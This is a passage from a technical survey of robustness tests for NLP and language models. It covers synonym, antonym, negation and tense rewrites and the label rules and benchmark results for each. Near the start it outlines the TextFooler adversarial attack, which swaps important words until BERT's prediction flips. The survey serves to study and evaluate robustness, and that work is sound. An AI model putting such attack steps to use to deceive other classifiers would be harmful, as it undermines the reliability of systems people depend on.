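4. If any remaining candidate changes the model's prediction, it chooses the one with the most similar text and stops. Otherwise it chooses the candidate that lowers the score for Y the most and moves on to the next word.

The table gives results for BERT on 1,000 test items per dataset. In the last column, the attack replaced words in random positions instead of starting with the most important ones.

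| Task | Original accuracy | After TextFooler | Words changed | After attack on random words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film reviews (MR) | 86.0% | 11.5% | 16.7% | 68.3% |
| News topic (AG's News) | 94.2% | 12.5% | 22.0% | 80.8% |
| NLI (SNLI) | 89.4% | 4.0% | 18.5% | 59.2% |

Most of the drop in scores on all three tasks depends on choosing the right words to replace. The low scores after TextFooler are therefore a worst case, and a synonym test that isn't aimed at a particular model should produce much smaller drops. TextFooler also exploits weaknesses specific to the model it targets. BERT still scored 87.9% on IMDB film reviews that had fooled an older type of network. A fixed test set built by attacking one model is therefore not equally hard for other models.

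Jin and colleagues asked people to label 100 original and rewritten items from each of two tasks. The labels for the original and rewritten versions agreed for 92% of the film reviews and 85% of the SNLI pairs. Even if the correct label had changed in the other 15% of SNLI pairs and BERT had labelled all of those correctly, its accuracy on the rewritten pairs would be only about 19%, so wrong labels alone cannot explain the drop in accuracy. However, Morris and colleagues later re-examined synonym attacks and found that many substitutions did not preserve meaning.

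The similarity check had less effect on SNLI than on film reviews, even though NLI labels depend more closely on exact meaning than sentiment labels do. Removing the check lowered BERT's accuracy on film reviews from 11.5% to 6.2%, which suggests that it had been blocking many bad substitutes. On SNLI, accuracy fell only from 4.0% to 3.6%. Jin and colleagues explain that the sentence vectors are not very sensitive to changes of meaning in short texts, and SNLI sentences average about eight words.

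In one of the errors they list, "One man shows the ransom money to the other" became "One man testify the ransom money to the other". "Testify" matches the wrong sense of "show" and is in the wrong verb form. In another example, the premise describes a running kid in a red hat, and the hypothesis "a kid is running" becomes "a girl is running". The correct label changes from entailment to neutral because the kid may be a boy. The same replacement would rarely affect the sentiment of a film review.

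Jin and colleagues also tried adding successful attacks to BERT's training data. When they attacked the retrained model, its accuracy was 18.7% on film reviews and 8.3% on SNLI, higher than before retraining but still very low.

### Training NLI models on synonyms

A model may fail on rewritten items because it has seen too few of them in training. Salvatore, Finger and colleagues (2024) tested this explanation in *A resampling-based method to evaluate NLI models* by varying how much of the training data contained synonyms. Their script replaced nouns with WordNet synonyms in both the premise and the hypothesis, and kept the label. It used the synonym that occurred most often in the dataset. If none occurred there, it used the one whose spelling was closest to the original, so "dog" could become "domestic dog".

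They drew 50,000 training pairs from each of two NLI collections, SNLI and MNLI, and applied a rewriting script to each pair with probability ρ. They used seven values of ρ, from 0 (no pairs) to 1 (every pair). For each value, they made five training samples and trained five models from 2018 and 2019: BERT, XLNet, ALBERT and two sizes of RoBERTa. They compared each model's accuracy on the original test set with its accuracy on a rewritten copy.

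The comparison used a paired test, which takes into account that each rewritten item has an original. With *n* test items, the statistic is

t = √*n* (A − B) / S,

where A and B are the accuracies on the original and rewritten items, and S is the standard deviation of the item-by-item differences. Salvatore and colleagues estimated by resampling how large t would be if the rewriting made no difference. They counted a model as failing if at least one of its five runs gave a p-value below 0.01.

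Five models, seven values of ρ and two collections gave 70 tests, and the models failed all but one, BERT on SNLI with ρ = 1. In most cases accuracy was higher on the original items. Salvatore and colleagues conclude that adding synonyms at this stage of training does not make a model treat equivalent sentences alike. They suggest that the cause may be the earlier stage, when the models learn from large amounts of unlabelled text.

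The count of 69 makes this conclusion look more secure than it is, because with so many test items even a small gap is statistically significant. If the answers to 9% of the roughly 9,800 SNLI test pairs changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right, S would be about 0.3, and a gap of 0.8 percentage points would be significant at the 1% level.

Faulty rewrites could easily produce a gap of that size. In the thesis version of the study, Salvatore reports that 82.2% of the rewritten SNLI pairs and 84.2% of the MNLI pairs in samples of 400 were grammatical and kept the logical relation, so about one pair in six was faulty. In one, "a light jean jacket" became "a visible light denim jacket" because the script treated "light" as a noun. Training on more rewritten pairs cannot teach a model to recover a relation that the rewriting has destroyed, so faulty pairs would leave a gap at every value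 of ρ, much as the study found.

Salvatore and colleagues reply that most pairs are sound. They also found 249 pairs in SNLI and 531 in MNLI, between 2% and 3% of each test set, that every model got right in the original and wrong after rewriting, whatever the value of ρ. Some of these failures came from bad substitutions. For example, the script replaced the "hood" of a garment with "punk", a synonym for "hood" in the sense of a gangster. But in one MNLI pair the script only changed "woman" to "adult female", and every model stopped recognising the entailment. Some of the failures on synonyms are therefore real, though the overall gap does not show how many.

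### Where the label survives

The table assumes that the substitute has the right sense and fits the grammar.

| Task | Does the label survive? | What to leave unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| Topic classification | Almost always | Names |
| Sentiment analysis | Usually | Words of praise or blame, unless the substitute is equally strong |
| NLI | Yes, if the old and new sentences entail each other | Quotations and reports of belief |
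| Finding an answer in a passage | Yes | The answer itself |
| Exams that test knowledge | Yes, outside technical vocabulary | Technical terms and names |
| Judging formality or style | Often not | No general rule |

Everyday concrete nouns are probably the safest words to replace, as long as the script avoids names and technical terms. Verbs are riskier because they often have many senses and require particular constructions, as "testify the ransom money" shows. Stopwords are best left unchanged, since replacing "when" or "none" can alter the logic of the whole sentence.

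Adjectives listed as synonyms often differ in degree or attitude. One of TextFooler's rewrites changes "contrived situations" in a negative film review to "engineered circumstances", which is a weaker criticism. Exact synonyms for adjectives seem scarce, since StylePTB has far fewer pairs with an adjective synonym than with an adjective antonym. These judgements about word classes rest mainly on individual examples, so a tester should check a sample of each class before copying the old labels to the new items.

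## Replacing words with antonyms

Replacing a word with its antonym usually changes a sentence's truth conditions, so the test needs a rule for labeling the new sentence. Treating the swap as a negation and reversing the original label works for some words in some sentences but gives the wrong label for others.

### Kinds of opposites

"Dead" and "alive" are complementary because together they cover every case, so a tree that isn't dead is alive. "Hot" and "cold" are gradable, with points between them on a scale, so soup that isn't hot may be lukewarm rather than cold. "Buy" and "sell" are converses, which describe the same relation from its two sides.

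| Kind | Original | Rewrite | Truth conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complementary | The tree is dead. | The tree is alive. | Exactly one is true |
| Gradable | The soup is hot. | The soup is cold. | At most one is true |
| Converse, verb replaced | Ana sold the car to Ben. | Ana bought the car from Ben. | Different: buyer and seller trade places |
| Converse, names exchanged too | Ana sold the car to Ben. | Ben bought the car from Ana. | Same |

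In the first two rows, the original entails that the rewrite is false. Only for the complementary pair does the falsity of the original also entail the rewrite. For converses the rule is

*x* sold *z* to *y* ⇔ *y* bought *z* from *x*,

so a script that replaces the verb and exchanges the two people produces a paraphrase.

Verbs such as "open" and "close" name actions that undo each other. Mohammad, Dorr and colleagues (2013), in *Computing Lexical Contrast*, asked about eight people to judge each of some 1,500 pairs of WordNet opposites, and 91.6% of the contrasting verb pairs were of this type. Not doing one of these actions doesn't imply doing the other, since a guard who did not close a gate may have left it alone. Judges often disagreed about whether a pair is complementary, meaning that it leaves no third possibility. For adjectives, an average of only 70% of judges gave the majority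 answer, so a tester can't expect a clean list of complementary pairs.

The effect of the replacement also depends on the word's place in the sentence. Even a complementary antonym negates the whole sentence only in simple cases such as "The tree is dead". For example, "Every dead tree fell" and "Every living tree fell" can both be true, although no tree is both dead and living.

### Antonyms from WordNet

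Methods that choose a substitute by its context are poorly suited to finding antonyms. Mohammad and colleagues found that highly contrasting word pairs have more similar contexts, on average, than synonyms do. Scripts therefore usually rely on WordNet's antonym links.

As with synonyms, the link may belong to the wrong sense. All three of the antonym examples that Lyu and colleagues give from StylePTB have this problem:

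- In a sentence predicting that investors' "confidence" will return, the script puts "diffidence". The investors had lost their trust in the market, whereas diffidence is shyness.
- "He noted that higher gasoline prices will help" becomes "He ignored that higher gasoline prices will help". "Ignored" is the opposite of "noted" in the sense of "noticed", but here the man was making a remark.
- A night of "original series" becomes a night of "unoriginal series". Original series are ones made for the channel, and they can be as unoriginal as any others, so the two sentences don't even conflict.

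Some of WordNet's antonym pairs are doubtful whichever sense of the words is meant. The judges in the study by Mohammad and colleagues found some contrast in nearly all the pairs, but considered only 60.2% of the noun pairs to be opposites, compared with 91.2% of the adjective pairs and 88.9% of the verb pairs. Nouns are still the largest antonym group in StylePTB. These percentages may be too low for a script that follows only direct links, because the sample also included indirect opposites, such as a word and a synonym of its antonym.

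WordNet also does not list many contrasting pairs as antonyms, including more than 90% of those in a set of questions from the GRE, an American admissions exam for graduate study.

Vahtola, Creutz and Tiedemann (2022), in *It Is Not Easy To Detect Paraphrases*, reviewed WordNet substitutions by hand. They removed sentences in which "thirsty" had replaced "hungry", and corrected grammatical errors such as "a evil idea". A tester who skips this step will confuse errors in the test sentences with errors made by the model.

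### Labels for grammar and sentiment

Labels for parts of speech, grammatical structure and names usually stay correct when a word is replaced with its antonym, so TextFlint recommends the swap for tasks that use these labels. Most exceptions are easy to avoid. For example, replacing "New" in "New York" destroys the name, and replacing "sold" with "bought" in "sold to Ben" requires changing "to" to "from".

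Replacing a word with its antonym can reverse a sentiment label or leave it unchanged, so no single rule gives the new label. Whether a word is positive or negative can depend on the noun it describes. For example, "cold" is a complaint about pizza but praise for beer. Replacing "simple" with "complicated" in "The plot was simple" leaves the sentiment unclear, because either word could be praise or criticism.

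A review can also express several opinions. Gui and colleagues have a rule for such reviews in aspect-based sentiment analysis, where the model must judge the opinion of one named thing. The rule changes "Tasty burgers, and crispy fries" to "Terrible burgers, but crispy fries", which reverses the label for the burgers and preserves the one for the fries. On 847 restaurant reviews with obvious opinion words, reversing the opinion of the named thing cut the average accuracy of ten models from 86.8% to 31.2%. BERT, a 2018 model, fell from 90.4% to 37.2%. Reversing only the other opinions, which preserves the label, cut average accuracy much less, from 87.8% to 67.7%.

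Another of their operations combines an antonym with a negation, turning "I love NLP" into "I don't hate NLP", and is supposed to preserve the sentiment. But someone who doesn't hate NLP could be indifferent to it, so the new sentence may be neutral.

### Labels for natural language inference

Let P be the premise, H the hypothesis, and H′ the hypothesis after the swap. Suppose H and H′ cannot both be true.

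If P entails H, P rules out H′, so the new label is contradiction. If P is neutral towards H, P cannot entail H′, since it would then rule out H, so the new label is neutral or contradiction. If P contradicts H, nothing follows about H′, because two incompatible statements can both be false.

In the table, H is "The soup is hot" and H′ is "The soup is cold".

| Premise | Label with "hot" | Label with "cold" |
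|---|---|---|
| The soup is boiling. | Entailment | Contradiction |
| The soup is in a blue bowl. | Neutral | Neutral |
| The soup is not cold. | Neutral | Contradiction |
| The soup is ice-cold. | Contradiction | Entailment |
| The soup is not hot. | Contradiction | Neutral |
| The soup is lukewarm. | Contradiction | Contradiction |

When H′ is the exact negation of H, as with "The tree is dead" and "The tree is alive", the rule covers all three labels. Entailment and contradiction swap, and neutral stays neutral. But replacing a word with its complementary antonym doesn't always produce an exact negation. "There are no trees in the garden" contradicts both "A dead tree stands in the garden" and "A living tree stands in the garden", so the label stays contradiction.

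The rule for entailment has exceptions too. A single premise can entail both "No dead tree stands in the garden" and "No living tree stands in the garden", because the two can be true together. The safest automatic test therefore starts from entailment items whose hypotheses are simple positive statements, and a person labels the rest.

### Single-word changes

Glockner, Shwartz and Goldberg (2018), in *Breaking NLI Systems with Sentences that Require Simple Lexical Inferences*, avoided the problem of the starting label by making each hypothesis from a copy of its premise, taken from SNLI's training data, with one word replaced by an antonym, a synonym or another related word. A premise always entails an unchanged copy of itself, so replacing a word with its antonym should normally produce a contradiction.

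"Breaking NLI Systems with Sentences that Require Simple Lexical Inferences" used WordNet antonyms only if both words had the same part of speech and similar enough word vectors. It also discarded a sentence if the new word formed a two-word sequence that occurred fewer than ten times in Wikipedia. Three people checked each pair, assuming that both sentences described the same event. The final set has 8,193 pairs.

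The table shows the accuracy of three neural networks trained on SNLI, a fourth (KIM) that also uses WordNet, and a rule that derives the label from the WordNet relation between the two words. The antonym column covers the 1,147 pairs in the larger of two antonym groups.

| System | SNLI test | New test | Antonyms | Synonyms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decomposable Attention (2016) | 84.7% | 51.9% | 41.6% | 97.5% |
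| Residual-Stacked-Encoder (2017) | 86.0% | 62.2% | 58.2% | 86.1% |
| ESIM (2017) | 87.9% | 65.6% | 70.4% | 99.7% |
| KIM (2018) | 88.6% | 83.5% | 86.5% | 92.1% |
| WordNet rule | – | 85.8% | 95.5% | 70.5% |

Glockner and colleagues attribute the high synonym scores to word overlap rather than knowledge of synonyms. A model that answers "entailment" when two sentences share nearly all their words will do well on synonyms and badly on antonyms. Training examples helped with particular pairs of words. ESIM's accuracy rose from 40.2% on replacements it had never seen in a contradiction during training to 98.5% on those it had seen at least 100 times.

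People scored an estimated 94.1%, so the items were easy for people. However, 87% of the pairs are contradictions, so a program that always answered "contradiction" would have beaten every system in the table. Glockner and colleagues acknowledge this imbalance and recommend using the set only alongside the original test.

Later models did better on ordinary NLI tests but still had trouble with antonyms. When Gui and colleagues applied antonym replacement to MNLI, the average accuracy of eight models from 2018 and 2019 fell from 88.6% to 65.3%. RoBERTa-large fell from 92.2% to 74.9%.

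### Exchanging antonyms between premise and hypothesis

When a premise and hypothesis contradict each other and each contains one of a pair of antonyms, swapping the antonyms preserves the contradiction label. Sanchez Carmona, Mitchell and Riedel (2018) used such swaps in *Behavior Analysis of NLI Models* to build a label-preserving antonym test. In one example, the premise describes a soccer game at sunset and the hypothesis describes a basketball game at sunrise. After the swap, the soccer game is at sunrise and the basketball game is at sunset, and the sentences still contradict each other.

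ESIM's accuracy fell only from 97.0% to 93.3%, and Decomposable Attention's stayed at 94.6%. A conditional encoder's accuracy fell from 82.0% to 73.2%. The first two models may have learned that antonymy works in both directions, or they may have ignored the exchange, which would also have kept their answers right.

Sanchez Carmona and colleagues therefore made a second set of edits, replacing one antonym with a synonym, hypernym or hyponym (a more specific word) of the other. For example, "An elderly woman sitting on a bench" contradicts "A young mother sits down". If "aged" replaces "young", the label becomes neutral, because the woman may not be a mother. About half of these edits changed the label. In one of the two resulting sets, ESIM's accuracy on the items with new labels was 55.4%, and 100 of its 131 errors on them repeated its prediction from before the edit.

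Word associations also helped the models on the original exchange test. In 89% of the items, the exchanged words had occurred together mostly in contradictions during training, so a model could score 89% by relying on that association. Accuracy was only 40% to 60% on the 40 items whose word order was new to the models. The sample is small, but it suggests that the models had not learned a general rule about antonyms.

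### Antonym plus negation

Replacing a word with its antonym and adding "not" can preserve the original meaning. "I'm guilty" and "I'm not innocent" are paraphrases, although they share fewer words than "I'm guilty" and "I'm not guilty". Vahtola and colleagues built the SemAntoNeg test on this pattern. For the input "I'm guilty", the options are "I'm innocent", "I'm not guilty" and "I'm not innocent".

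The test set contains 788 groups of four sentences. Each group has a subtitle sentence containing "not" and an adjective, plus three variants of it. Each sentence serves once as the input, with the other three as answer options, which gives 3,152 items. A model turns the sentences into vectors, and its answer is the option whose vector has the highest cosine similarity to the input's. Random guessing would score 33.3%.

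The 114 models scored between almost zero and 93.6%. The best was a version of RoBERTa-large, a 2019 model, with further training on NLI. all-MiniLM-L6-v2, the most downloaded model in the software library that Vahtola and colleagues used, scored 1.9%. Models that score so far below chance systematically prefer the wrong sentence. The weakest paraphrase models usually chose the option that shared the most words with the input, which differed from it only by "not" and had the opposite meaning.

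Some of the remaining errors may come from WordNet's antonym pairs. The best models all missed the same 105 items, of which 70 paired "possible" with "actual" and 17 paired "same" with "other". With the first pair, the test counts "That's not possible" as a paraphrase of "That's actual", but the two sentences conflict because whatever is actual must also be possible.

Gradable adjectives cause a milder problem. In SemAntoNeg, the right option for "That is good" is "That is not bad", which is weaker praise. The item still works because the other two options are "That is bad" and "That is not good", but a test that required exact equivalence would have to exclude it. SemAntoNeg also covers only adjectives, and "good" alone appears in more than 270 inputs.

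In *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings*, Cao (2025) repeated the test with newer models that produce sentence vectors for many purposes, such as search. Eight of them averaged 58.6%, while two older models averaged 33.3%, the same as guessing. In a further comparison, gte-Qwen2-7B-instruct, a 2024 model built on a large language model, scored 81.8%, but another model of similar size scored only 58.5%.

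Cao then used 200 groups of SemAntoNeg sentences to learn which numbers in a vector best separated paraphrases from negations, and gave those numbers more weight. This raised the average of the eight models from 59.2% to 73.7% without retraining them. Their vectors evidently contained some information about negation, but it had too little influence on the similarity score.

### Negation tests in 2026

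Recent work on large language models tests negation more often than antonym replacement. For example, *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning* (2026) uses antonym prediction only as a baseline for its negation tasks. Negation and antonymy are closely related because English forms many antonyms with a negative prefix, as in "unoriginal". *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) reports very different accuracy when the same negation is expressed with a prefix rather than the word "not".

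Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) built the largest of the new tests in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, with 105,048 examples from six benchmarks. They added "not", "n't", "never" or "by no means" to each question, so that "What is the capital of Spain?" became "What is not the capital of Spain?" Almost any city except Madrid is a correct answer to the new question. They counted how often a model that had answered the original question correctly gave the same answer to the negated one.

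| Model | Same answer after negation |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct (2024) | 71.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 52.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 39.7% |
| Gemma 3-27B-IT (2025) | 37.4% |

When a question is negated, a high rate of unchanged answers is a failure, as it would be for an antonym swap that turns entailment into contradiction. A model might take "not" for a slip, though, because people rarely ask what is *not* the capital of Spain. Yoon and colleagues checked that the questions were grammatical and unambiguous, but that check doesn't rule out unusual questions.

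Models repeated the old answer more often when they had been more confident in it. They also tended to give particular alternatives, such as "Paris" for a city, and failed more often when one of these was the answer they had to avoid.

A model that fails in this way may still be able to process negation. *How Language Models Process Negation* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found that open-weight models that often answer wrongly have internal components that handle negation correctly. In the later layers, attention modules, which pass information between words, favoured simple shortcuts, and disabling these modules greatly improved accuracy on questions with negation.

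## Changing the tense

Changing the tense of a sentence moves its event to another time, so the original label stays correct only if the answer doesn't depend on when the event happens.

### What tense contributes

Let *q* stand for a statement without a tense, such as "the guard close the gate". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Tense and Aspect* (2014) gives the standard rules of temporal logic:

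past *q* is true at time *t* ⇔ *q* is true at some time before *t*

future *q* is true at time *t* ⇔ *q* is true at some time after *t*

Under these rules, the past-tense and future-tense versions of a sentence neither entail nor contradict each other. For example, a guard who closed the gate yesterday may or may not close it tomorrow.

The rule for the past is too loose for much ordinary speech. Esipova, Theiler and Champollion (2020), in *Introduction to Semantics*, give the example of someone who says on a road trip, "I didn't turn off the stove." The speaker doesn't mean that she has never turned it off in her life. She is talking about that morning. Semanticists therefore add a topic time T, the time the speaker is talking about, to the speech time S and the event time E. "Yesterday Hannah petted Fido" is true if

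T = yesterday, T < S, and Hannah pets Fido at some time E within T.

The future tense requires S < T instead of T < S. Yesterday cannot come after the moment of speaking, so a script that changes "petted" to "will pet" but leaves "yesterday" in place produces a sentence that is never true. In "The train departs at five o'clock tomorrow", a present-tense verb refers to the future, so changing "departs" to "departed" makes it clash with "tomorrow".

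Reported speech causes errors that are harder to notice. In "The guard said that the gate was open", the gate was probably open when he spoke, because English usually shifts "is" to "was" after a past-tense "said". If a script changes only "said" to "says", the sentence is still grammatical, but it now means that the gate was open at some time before he speaks.

Changing the tense of a sentence about a sequence of events requires coordinated changes to several verbs. The future version of "The guard closed the gate after the visitors left" is "The guard will close the gate after the visitors leave", where only the first verb takes "will". A rule that puts every verb into the future would produce "after the visitors will leave", which is ungrammatical.

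### Tense and aspect

Aspect is how a sentence presents an event, for example as ongoing or completed. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach described tenses by the order of the speech time S, the event time E and a reference time R, from which the speaker views the event.

| Sentence | Order of times |
|---|---|
| The guard closed the gate. | E and R together, then S |
| The guard has closed the gate. | E, then R and S together |
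| The guard had closed the gate. | E, then R, then S |
| The guard will close the gate. | S, then E and R together |
| The guard will have closed the gate. | S, then E, then R |

TextFlint's example of a tense change really changes the aspect, from the progressive ("is studying") to the perfect ("has studied"). Both "is" and "has" are in the present tense.

Changing a verb's aspect can change an NLI label even when the event stays in the past. Kober, Bijl de Vroe and Steedman (2019), in *Temporal and Aspectual Entailment*, point out that "Elizabeth has gone to Meryton" entails that she is in Meryton now, whereas "Elizabeth went to Meryton" does not.

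The effect of removing the progressive depends on the verb. "Sam was pushing a cart" entails "Sam pushed a cart", but "Sam was building a house" doesn't entail "Sam built a house", since he may never have finished. Linguists call this the imperfective paradox. A script that changes "was building" to "built" must distinguish activities, like pushing a cart, from accomplishments, which have a natural endpoint, like building a house.

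### Tagging and conjugating verbs

The simplest way to change a tense automatically is to find the verb and conjugate it in the new tense. Moradi and Samwald (2021), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Language Models to Input Perturbations*, used part-of-speech tags to identify verbs and their subjects. A conjugation program then changed present simple or continuous verbs to the past, or past ones to the present. For example, "Why in tennis are zero points called love?" became "Why in tennis were zero points called love?"

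They intended the test only for tasks in which tense doesn't affect the output, and kept the old labels without checking the rewritten items. The tennis question shows why this can work. The task was to identify the type of question, and a question about a reason is still about a reason when it is put in the past tense.

The table gives results for RoBERTa, a 2019 model, with at most one edit per item. For comparison, the last column gives results for a different edit that introduces an agreement error, as in "What do a barometer measure?" The scores are accuracy for sentiment, correlation for sentence similarity, and F1 (which combines precision and recall) for the other tasks.

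| Task | Original | Tense changed | Agreement error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type of question | 93.1 | 89.4 | 89.5 |
| Sentiment | 94.0 | 88.6 | 88.7 |
| Recognition of names | 93.3 | 89.4 | 88.6 |
| Sentence similarity | 83.9 | 76.7 | 75.7 |
| Question answering | 94.9 | 91.2 | 89.7 |

Agreement errors lowered the scores about as much as tense changes did, although an agreement error doesn't change when the event happens. Much of the drop after a tense change may therefore come from unusual or faulty verb forms rather than from the new time.

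Changing the tense lowered the scores of BERT, RoBERTa, XLNet and ELMo, all from 2018 or 2019, by 1.3 to 7.9 points. The drop was largest on sentence similarity for every model. If the edit changes the tense of only one sentence in a pair, the two become slightly less similar, so the original label may no longer be correct.

Moradi and Samwald also asked 20 people whether rewritten texts were understandable and kept the same meaning. They said yes for 94% of the texts, but this figure combines tense changes with misspellings, repeated words and agreement errors. Raters also gave StylePTB's tense changes perfect scores for keeping the content, so people may overlook a change of time when they judge meaning.

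### LIT: editing the meaning representation

Li, Shengshuo and colleagues (2020), in *Linguistically-Informed Transformations (LIT)*, built a system that edits a representation of a sentence's meaning and then generates a new sentence from it. It works in four steps:

1. A parser analyses the sentence with the English Resource Grammar, a hand-written grammar that took more than twenty years to build. Besides a syntax tree, the parser produces a meaning representation. For "Alice saw Bob", this contains a seeing event *e*, with Alice as the one who sees and Bob as the one seen, and marks *e* as past.
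2. A rule edits the representation. To change the tense, it changes the mark on *e*. To make a cleft, it adds an element for "it is ... who", giving "It is Alice who saw Bob".
3. The same grammar, run in the other direction, generates the sentences that express the edited representation. It cannot produce "Alice may will see Bob", because it doesn't accept that sentence as English.
4. GPT-2, a 2019 language model, ranks the candidates by perplexity, and LIT keeps the one that ranks best.

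The perplexity of a text with *n* words *w*₁, ..., *w*ₙ is

exp(−(1/*n*) Σ ln p(*w*ᵢ | *w*₁, ..., *w*ᵢ₋₁)),

where p is the probability the model gives each word after reading the words before it. Natural sentences tend to have low perplexity. (Language models actually read tokens, which can be parts of words.)

Three annotators judged 50 sentences of each kind. The majority found all of the present and future sentences grammatical, as well as 96% of the past sentences and 82% of those that were both past and passive. Grammatical sentences can still contain unwanted changes. In one of LIT's examples, "Two guards are standing at the exit" becomes "Two guards will stand at the exit", which loses the progressive as well as the present tense.

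LIT's main limitation is its low coverage. It produced at least one rewrite of both sentences for only 21.0% of MNLI pairs and 19.7% of SNLI pairs. The grammar is more likely to fail on complicated sentences, so the resulting tests overrepresent simple ones. The tests of mismatched tenses are smaller still, with 221 and 262 pairs from an MNLI evaluation set of about 10,000.

### LIT's label rules and results

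In LIT's notation, a code before the semicolon applies to the premise, and a code after it to the hypothesis. A code after a plus sign applies to both. Thus "f;p" means a future premise with a past hypothesis, "p;f" means the reverse, and "pa;pa" means that both sentences are passive. (One passage in the paper exchanges "f;p" and "p;f", but its worked examples follow this order.) For a premise P and a hypothesis H, the label rules are

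y(f(P), p(H)) = y(p(P), f(H)) = neutral

y(pa(P), pa(H)) = y(P, H).

For example, "Alice is driving a car" contradicts "Alice is playing piano". With "f;p" the pair becomes "Alice will be driving a car" and "Alice was playing piano", and the label becomes neutral.

The table shows RoBERTa-large's accuracy on MNLI. For the last column, Li and colleagues trained the model on the original training data plus rewritten pairs. Each added pair had only one transformation, so the combinations in the last four rows were new to the model.

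| Rewrite | Original pairs | Rewritten pairs | Rewritten pairs, after added training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future premise, past hypothesis (f;p) | 93.2% | 5.4% | 99.1% |
| Past premise, future hypothesis (p;f) | 91.6% | 42.0% | 99.6% |
| Both passive (pa;pa) | 95.3% | 91.0% | 91.8% |
| f;p, both passive | 94.9% | 6.8% | 94.9% |
| p;f, both passive | 93.4% | 32.8% | 98.4% |
| f;p, both clefts | 94.2% | 6.2% | 76.1% |
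| p;f, both clefts | 91.0% | 34.4% | 87.5% |

Two sizes of BERT and a smaller RoBERTa showed the same pattern, scoring below 9% when the premise was in the future tense and the hypothesis in the past tense. Li and colleagues suggest that the models had seen too few examples. Only 2.95% of the MNLI sentences that LIT could analyse were in the future tense.

The label rule is the same for both orders, so it doesn't explain why the models did so much better with a future hypothesis. Perhaps the people who wrote MNLI's neutral hypotheses often speculated about what would happen next, and the models learned to associate "will" in a hypothesis with the neutral label.

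The drop on passives is small, about ten of roughly 230 answers. RoBERTa gave the same label before and after the rewrite for 94.0% of these pairs.

### Is "neutral" the right label?

Three experts checked 100 randomly chosen rewritten pairs. They agreed with the inferred label on 92% of the label-preserving pairs and 76% of the label-changing ones, or 79% overall. These percentages imply that only about 20 of the 100 pairs were label-preserving, so the 92% is a rough estimate. But if about 8% of the labels on passive pairs are wrong, bad rewrites could explain the whole 4.3-point drop.

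Wrong labels can't explain as much of the drop on mismatched tenses, at least by the experts' standard. If 24% of the neutral labels are wrong and RoBERTa answered all of those pairs correctly, its accuracy with a future premise and a past hypothesis would rise from 5.4% to 29.4%, still 64 points below its score on the original pairs. With a past premise and a future hypothesis, the same correction gives 66.0%, still 26 points below. The 24% also covers pairs in which LIT added "may" to the premise, so the error rate for tense alone could be higher or lower.

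Li and colleagues give one exception to their rule, the pair "Alice died" and "Alice will be eating", which contradict each other. Entailments can also hold across tenses. For example, "The museum will reopen" implies that it was open before.

The more serious problem is the convention that a premise and a hypothesis describe the same event. Under this convention, "Alice will be driving a car" and "Alice was driving a car" contradict each other, because one drive cannot be both past and future. The label is neutral only if the sentences may describe different drives. Likewise, the neutral label for the guard who "will close" the gate is correct only if there may be two closings. The labels in SNLI and MNLI favor the same-event reading, so "contradiction" is a defensible answer for a model trained on them, but LIT counts it as an error.

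How much of the drop is model error therefore depends on which wrong labels RoBERTa gave, but Li and colleagues report only accuracy and consistency. If RoBERTa mostly answered "entailment" for pairs that had been entailments, it was ignoring the tense. If it mostly answered "contradiction", it may have detected the mismatch in tense and applied a different labelling convention from the test's.

An independent dataset supports part of the rule. Kober and colleagues labelled 11,138 pairs of short sentences with related verbs, such as "buy" and "own", in seven combinations of tense and aspect. When both sentences were in the simple past, 56% of the pairs were entailments. The share was 1% when the premise was in the future and the hypothesis in the simple past, and zero when those tenses were swapped. But the only labels were entailment and non-entailment, so the dataset does not show whether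 a pair with mismatched tenses is neutral or a contradiction. Even with two labels, the two annotators at first disagreed on just under 20% of the pairs.

In the same data, the rule does not extend to every difference in tense. When the premise was in the present progressive and the hypothesis in the future, 28% of the pairs were entailments. For example, "John is visiting London" entails "John will leave London".

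Doubts about the labels also affect the near-perfect scores after training. Every pair with one past and one future sentence is labelled "neutral", so a model can succeed by detecting the mismatch alone. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the model may have learned to do this. If experts reject about a quarter of the labels, a model that scores 99% is also reproducing the labelling rule's mistakes.

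The passive combinations don't rule out the trick, because "will" and "was" still appear in a passive. The tense mismatch may be harder to spot in clefts, since each adds a present-tense "is", as in "It is Alice who will be driving a car". This could explain the lower scores on clefts.

A tester can avoid much of the dispute by scoring only entailment versus non-entailment. Most of the remaining exceptions involve words such as "reopen", which a person can look for in a sample.

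### Tense and aspect tests from 2025 and 2026

Lu, Jin and Yanaka (2025), in *LLMs Struggle with NLI for Perfect Aspect*, used these two labels in a test with 1,350 pairs in Chinese and 1,350 in Japanese. They state in the prompt that the speech time of both sentences is now and that neither leaves out any information about time. The premise that Hanako will already have quit her job when Taro graduates next year does not entail "Hanako has already quit her job". The table gives accuracy on pairs like this, with a future premise and a present hypothesis.

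| Model | Chinese | Japanese |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (2023) | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024) | 86.7% | 42.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | 2.2% | 0.0% |
| Llama 3.1-70B (2024) | 0.0% | 73.3% |
| Qwen3-32B (2025) | 0.0% | 33.3% |

Wrong labels are an unlikely explanation, since native speakers matched the intended labels 94% of the time in Chinese and 100% in Japanese on a sample of 30 pairs. Chinese uses the same marker for the perfect in all tenses, so the hypothesis often repeats part of the premise word for word. Lu and colleagues suggest that the models relied on this overlap. Most of the models also answered "entailment" for some Japanese pairs whose markers differed, so overlap cannot be the only cause.

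*The Imperfective Paradox in Large Language Models* (Ma and Miyao, 2026) tests a change of aspect in English by checking whether models infer "The carpenter built a gazebo" from "The carpenter was building a gazebo". The correct label is neutral. Six of seven small open-weight models, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, inferred completion in at least 94% of such items, and the seventh, Qwen2.5-7B (2024), did so in 53%. All seven correctly inferred "ran" from "was running" at least 97% of the time, but a model that always treats an ongoing action as completed would do the same.

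The models often inferred completion even when a storm had destroyed the unfinished gazebo in the premise. Their accuracy in such cases was between 3% and 47%. This is stronger evidence of error than the result for uninterrupted building, where an ordinary reader might also assume that the carpenter finished. Ma and Miyao took their labels from linguistic theory and instructed the models to avoid common-sense assumptions.

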